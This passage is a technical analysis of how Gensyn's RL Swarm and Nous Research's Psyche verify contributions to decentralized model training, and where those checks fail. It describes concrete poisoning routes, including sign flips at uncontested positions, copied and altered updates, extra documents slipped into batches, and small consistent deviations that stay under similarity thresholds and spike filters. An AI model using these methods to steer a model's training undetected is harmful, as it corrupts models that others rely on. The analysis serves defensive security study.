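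Gensyn probably never applied these tools to swarm rollouts. The main evidence is that Amico and colleagues describe no verification step in their account of the open demonstration. In November 2025, nine months after the Verde paper, Blagoev and colleagues still left reproducible kernels to future work, although one of them, Oğuzhan Ersoy, had also worked on Verde. Gensyn advertises swarm contributions as "logged and verifiable" and names verification as part of its network, but it describes no check on a rollout.

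The kernels are now part of a separate product, the Reproducible Execution Environment. According to Gensyn, this product runs models with up to 72 billion parameters and issues a receipt for each run, and anyone can check the receipt by repeating the run on supported hardware. The documentation does not connect these receipts with RL Swarm.

Blagoev and colleagues expect reproducible kernels to be a perfect defence in a network where all nodes have the same model and the random seeds are public, because any node could then replay another's generation exactly. In RL Swarm, where owners choose their own models, a receipt could show only that an answer came from the model a node claims to run. The owner may have trained that model to insert an unwanted phrase, which would still reach other nodes even though the receipt was genuine.

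### On-chain identity and participation points

Participants logged in with an email address or an existing account, such as a Google account. Alchemy, a wallet provider, created and stored blockchain keys for each participant's account. The node created a file named swarm.pem that held its own identity. The software then registered that identity on Gensyn's test blockchain, which linked the node to the account.

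One account could have many nodes, each with its own identity. The Gensyn repository explains how to set this up and how to run several nodes on one machine with several GPUs. It mentions no deposit, identity check or penalty for bad rollouts.

Gensyn gave nodes participation points and ranked them on a leaderboard. After the switch to CodeZero, nodes still running the old tasks stopped earning points until their owners updated the software. Nodes earned points for activity, and the repository mentions no test of whether the answers they shared helped anyone. The points' value to participants is unclear. Blagoev and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that they knew of no active decentralized reinforcement learning system that paid money, which suggests that participants had little to gain financially from faking work in RL Swarm.

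On-chain identities can show which node took part, but they do little to limit a saboteur's influence. When nodes sample shared rollouts uniformly, a saboteur's influence depends on how many rollouts they contribute. Someone who adds 100 nodes to a swarm of 1,000 supplies about 9% of the pool if all nodes share equally, whether the new nodes belong to one account or a hundred. A receiving node could use the identities to cap the rollouts it takes from each account, but one person can open several accounts with different email addresses.

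Gensyn's documentation now lists RL Swarm among its archived test-network products, which the company no longer actively maintains. The code is still public, and people can still join swarms that others operate, but no official swarms are running.

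## Comparing model updates in Nous Research's Psyche

Psyche's clients exchange model updates instead of rollouts, so the checks that INTELLECT-2 and grail-v0 used on generated text do not apply. The first run pretrained Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, the main description of the network, gives a target of 20 trillion tokens for the run. Reinforcement learning was to come later.

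No reinforcement learning run on Psyche has been documented since. The clearest later case of post-training on the network is Hermes 4.3, a 36-billion-parameter model that Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes as the company's first production model post-trained entirely on Psyche. Post-training can include reinforcement learning, but the announcement mentions neither rollouts nor rewards. A copy of the model card, LM Studio's *hermes-4.3-36b*, refers to newly synthesized training material, which suggests that the model learned from finished examples. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* (2026), which lists the company's releases up to February 2026, names only Hermes 4.3 as trained on Psyche.

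The Hermes run used 24 nodes in data centres and processed 144,000 tokens per second. Nous Research also trained the model conventionally, and the Psyche version did better on a set of tests. This is good evidence that the nodes' updates were mostly sound, but the company describes no check that would have caught a false one. It calls the network "secured by the consensus of the Solana blockchain", but consensus only settles what the ledger contains. The updates travelled outside the blockchain, so consensus could not confirm that the nodes had calculated them correctly.

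### What a client sends

A gradient is a list with one number for every weight in the model, showing how to change that weight to reduce the error on a batch of text. Sending whole gradients over the internet would take far too long. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024), in *DeMo*, describe the compression method on which Psyche builds:

1. The client computes the gradient on its batch and adds it to its momentum, a running sum of past gradients.
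2. It cuts the momentum into blocks of 64 × 64 numbers and applies the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG image compression also uses. This expresses each block as a mixture of 4,096 wave patterns, with a coefficient for the strength of each.
3. It sends the $k$ largest coefficients of each block, along with their positions.
4. It subtracts all or part of what it sent from its momentum. The rest stays there and may become large enough to send later.

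For a model with about 1.2 billion parameters, the standard method transmitted 2,417 MB per GPU at every step. With $k = 8$, this method transmitted 28 MB, and the trained model scored slightly higher on all three benchmarks.

Psyche can shrink the updates by another factor of more than three by sending only the sign of each coefficient. This also limits dishonest clients, because if the others accept only +1 and −1, no client can dominate an average by sending enormous numbers. However, with 24 clients and $k = 8$, a block of 4,096 positions receives at most 192 entries, so a dishonest client can still be the only one to select some positions, where no other entry would offset its value.

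### Why honest updates differ

Rounding differences between GPUs rule out an exact comparison here too, and compression magnifies them. Suppose an update has room for one more coefficient, and the two largest remaining are 0.410 and 0.409. Another GPU may compute them as 0.409 and 0.410, so its client sends the other position. The second update then has one missing entry and one extra entry, even though each coefficient changed by only 0.001.

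The second reason Nous Research gives is that the clients never average their uncompressed data, so their copies of the model drift slightly apart, and what a client selects depends on its own copy. The company still considers the copies similar enough that two clients given the same data should produce similar updates.

The momentum may cause larger differences than the weights do. At each step it follows the rule

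$$M_t = \beta M_{t-1} + G_t$$

where $G_t$ is the new gradient and $\beta$ determines how quickly old gradients fade. Peng and colleagues used $\beta = 0.999$, at which a gradient from 100 steps ago still counts for 90% of its original size, unless the client has sent it in the meantime. Every client has processed different batches and so has different leftovers. Suppose a shared batch adds 0.10 at some position, where one client has +0.30 left over and another has −0.20. They end up with about +0.40 and −0.10. The first client may send a plus sign, while the second sends a minus sign or leaves the position out.

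To repeat a client's work exactly, a validator would need that client's momentum and its copy of the weights. For a 40-billion-parameter model, each takes about 80 GB at two bytes per number, and Psyche compresses updates to avoid transfers that large. Reproducible arithmetic like the kind Arun and colleagues developed for Verde would not be enough for Psyche, because two clients whose GPUs round identically would still start from different momentum.

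Checking an update also takes more computing than checking a rollout. There is no shortcut like prefill for recomputing a gradient, so repeating one batch in ten adds a full 10% to the computing.

### The coordinator, witnesses and Bloom filters

The coordinator, a program on the Solana blockchain, keeps the list of clients and moves the run from one phase to the next. It also publishes a random seed that determines which clients train on which data and which act as witnesses. As in INTELLECT-2, participants therefore do not pick their own work.

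If a client stops delivering, other clients report it to the coordinator, which removes it after enough reports and has its data processed again. Enough dishonest clients could presumably remove an honest one the same way.

Each client broadcasts its update with a SHA-256 hash, according to Galaxy Research, part of an investment firm. The hash only fixes which data the client sent. Galaxy Research treats it as proof that the client did the work correctly, which it isn't, because random numbers have a valid hash too.

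Witnesses report which updates they received. To keep the reports short, they use Bloom filters, which are rows of bits that all start at 0. For each update received, several hash functions turn its identifier into positions in the row, and the witness sets those bits to 1.

Suppose a filter has ten bits and two hash functions, and a witness has received the updates of clients A and B.

| Client | Positions | Bits in the witness's filter | What a reader concludes |
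|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 7 | 1 and 1 | Probably received |
| B | 4 and 7 | 1 and 1 | Probably received |
| C | 3 and 7 | 0 and 1 | Certainly not received |
| D | 2 and 4 | 1 and 1 | Probably received, though D sent nothing |

D is a false positive, since A and B happen to have set both of its bits. Such errors become rarer in longer filters. With $n$ updates, $m$ bits and $h$ hash functions, their probability is approximately

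$$\left(1 - e^{-hn/m}\right)^{h}$$

For 24 updates, 256 bits and three hash functions (invented sizes), the false-positive rate is about 1.5%. The filter takes 32 bytes, while a list of 24 full hashes would take 768. Nous Research accepts occasional errors in return for sending less data.

A Bloom filter can show only that an update arrived, and this limitation matters more than false positives. If B had sent random signs, the witness would still have set two bits for B's identifier. Nous Research lists "liveness and correctness" among the things witnesses verify, but even a quorum, the minimum number of witnesses whose reports must agree, confirms only receipt unless the witnesses also examine the contents.

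### Three measures of similarity

To test correctness, Nous Research proposes giving two clients the same data and comparing their updates. The comparison uses three measures:

- The Jaccard index is the number of elements two sets share, divided by the number of elements that appear in either. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common.
- The Manhattan distance is the sum of the absolute differences at all positions.
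- The Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two lists differ.

Suppose a block has eight positions and each client sends four signs. The client that repeats the work obtains

$$(+1,\ 0,\ -1,\ +1,\ 0,\ +1,\ 0,\ 0)$$

The table compares this reference with four possible submissions. The Jaccard index here uses only the positions that each client selected.

| Submission | Jaccard | Manhattan | Hamming |
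|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: a near-tie puts the last sign at position 7 instead of 6 | 0.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Signs at positions 3 and 4 swapped | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| All four signs reversed | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Sign at position 6 reversed | 1 | 2 | 1 |

All three false submissions get a perfect Jaccard score, including the one that pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction. The Hamming distance is the same for the swap and the honest near-tie. The Manhattan distance separates those two, but the submission in the last row, which has a single reversed sign, scores at least as well as the honest one on every measure.

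Nous Research expects each measure to make up for the weaknesses of the others. It warns that an attacker could make differences cancel so that the Manhattan distance stays the same. The distance is a sum of absolute differences, which cannot cancel each other, but an attacker can keep the total unchanged by moving some values closer to the reference and others further away.

When updates contain only signs, the three measures overlap a good deal. Let each client select $k$ positions, of which $s$ are the same, and let $f$ be the number of shared positions with opposite signs. Then

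$$J = \frac{s}{2k - s}, \qquad D_{\text{Hamming}} = 2(k-s) + f, \qquad D_{\text{Manhattan}} = 2(k-s) + 2f$$

All three depend only on $s$ and $f$, so any two of them determine the third. None shows which positions differ, and an attacker's choice of positions may matter more than their number. A validator could at least check whether the differences fall on nearly tied coefficients, where honest machines should differ most often.

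If two clients send conflicting updates for the same batch, a third has to repeat the work to show which is at fault. A client could also skip the work, wait for its partner's update, change a few signs and send the result as its own. The copy would match the partner's update more closely than honest work would. The hash would prevent this if both clients had to publish their hashes before either revealed its data, but Galaxy Research describes the hash and the update being sent together.

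There is also little time to check an update. Clients generate it in one step, witnesses report on it in the next, and clients apply it in the step after that. Recomputing it before then would take about as long as a client needs for its own next batch. Nous Research does not specify whether the comparison has to finish before the update changes the model.

### Psyche's verification status

In *Democratizing AI*, Nous Research wrote that it had a theoretical model for verification but that "a practical implementation is still an open problem". Its development partner, LambdaClass, wrote in *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research* that selected nodes "should recompute" another node's training, and that the similarity measures were still being explored.

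The front page of Psyche's documentation says that consensus, game theory and careful design "will ensure" a coherent model, but it names no test for false updates. Neither Nous Research nor LambdaClass reports using the comparison in a run or gives acceptance thresholds or error rates, so it is unclear whether clients compared duplicated work during Consilience or the Hermes run.

Galaxy Research describes one safeguard that Nous Research added during Consilience. After a handful of sudden rises in the model's error, the team returned to an earlier copy of the weights and added a filter that skips an update if the error or the gradient's size is several standard deviations from its usual value. Such spikes also occur in ordinary pretraining, and Galaxy Research does not suggest that anyone caused these deliberately. The filter can stop large, sudden disturbances whatever their cause, but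 an attacker could avoid it by making small changes over time.

Both runs are also weak evidence of how Psyche would handle machines run by strangers, because screening was planned for the test network and the Hermes nodes were in data centres.

### Small changes within the accepted range

The main danger of a tolerant comparison, as Nous Research acknowledges, is that attackers can influence a run subtly and consistently if the limits are too loose. If the limits are too strict, honest clients fail. The company says only experiments can show how far someone could steer a run this way, but it has published none.

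A client could add a few documents to its assigned batch. The coordinator's seed determines which data the client should use, but the update does not show whether the client used anything else. If the extra documents make up 1% of the batch, most of the gradient still comes from the assigned text, and the resulting change in the update may be smaller than the differences that leftover momentum causes between honest clients' updates.

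An attacker whose updates are each as close to the reference as an honest client's can still build up a much larger total deviation by always deviating in the same direction. Suppose an honest client's update deviates by one unit at each step, in a random direction. After 10,000 steps these deviations mostly cancel, leaving a total of around $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$ units. An attacker who deviates by one unit in the same direction every time reaches 10,000 units. Averaging with 23 honest clients reduces both totals by the same factor, so the attacker's remains 100 times larger.

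A validator could look for this by keeping a running total of each client's deviations. If the validator repeated 100 of the 10,000 steps, random deviations would add up to about 10 units and consistent ones to 100. In practice the totals would be harder to tell apart. A client's leftover momentum changes slowly, so honest deviations can also point the same way for many steps. An attacker could also spread the changes over several identities so that each had only a small total. Nous Research's proposal compares single results and doesn't include a running total.
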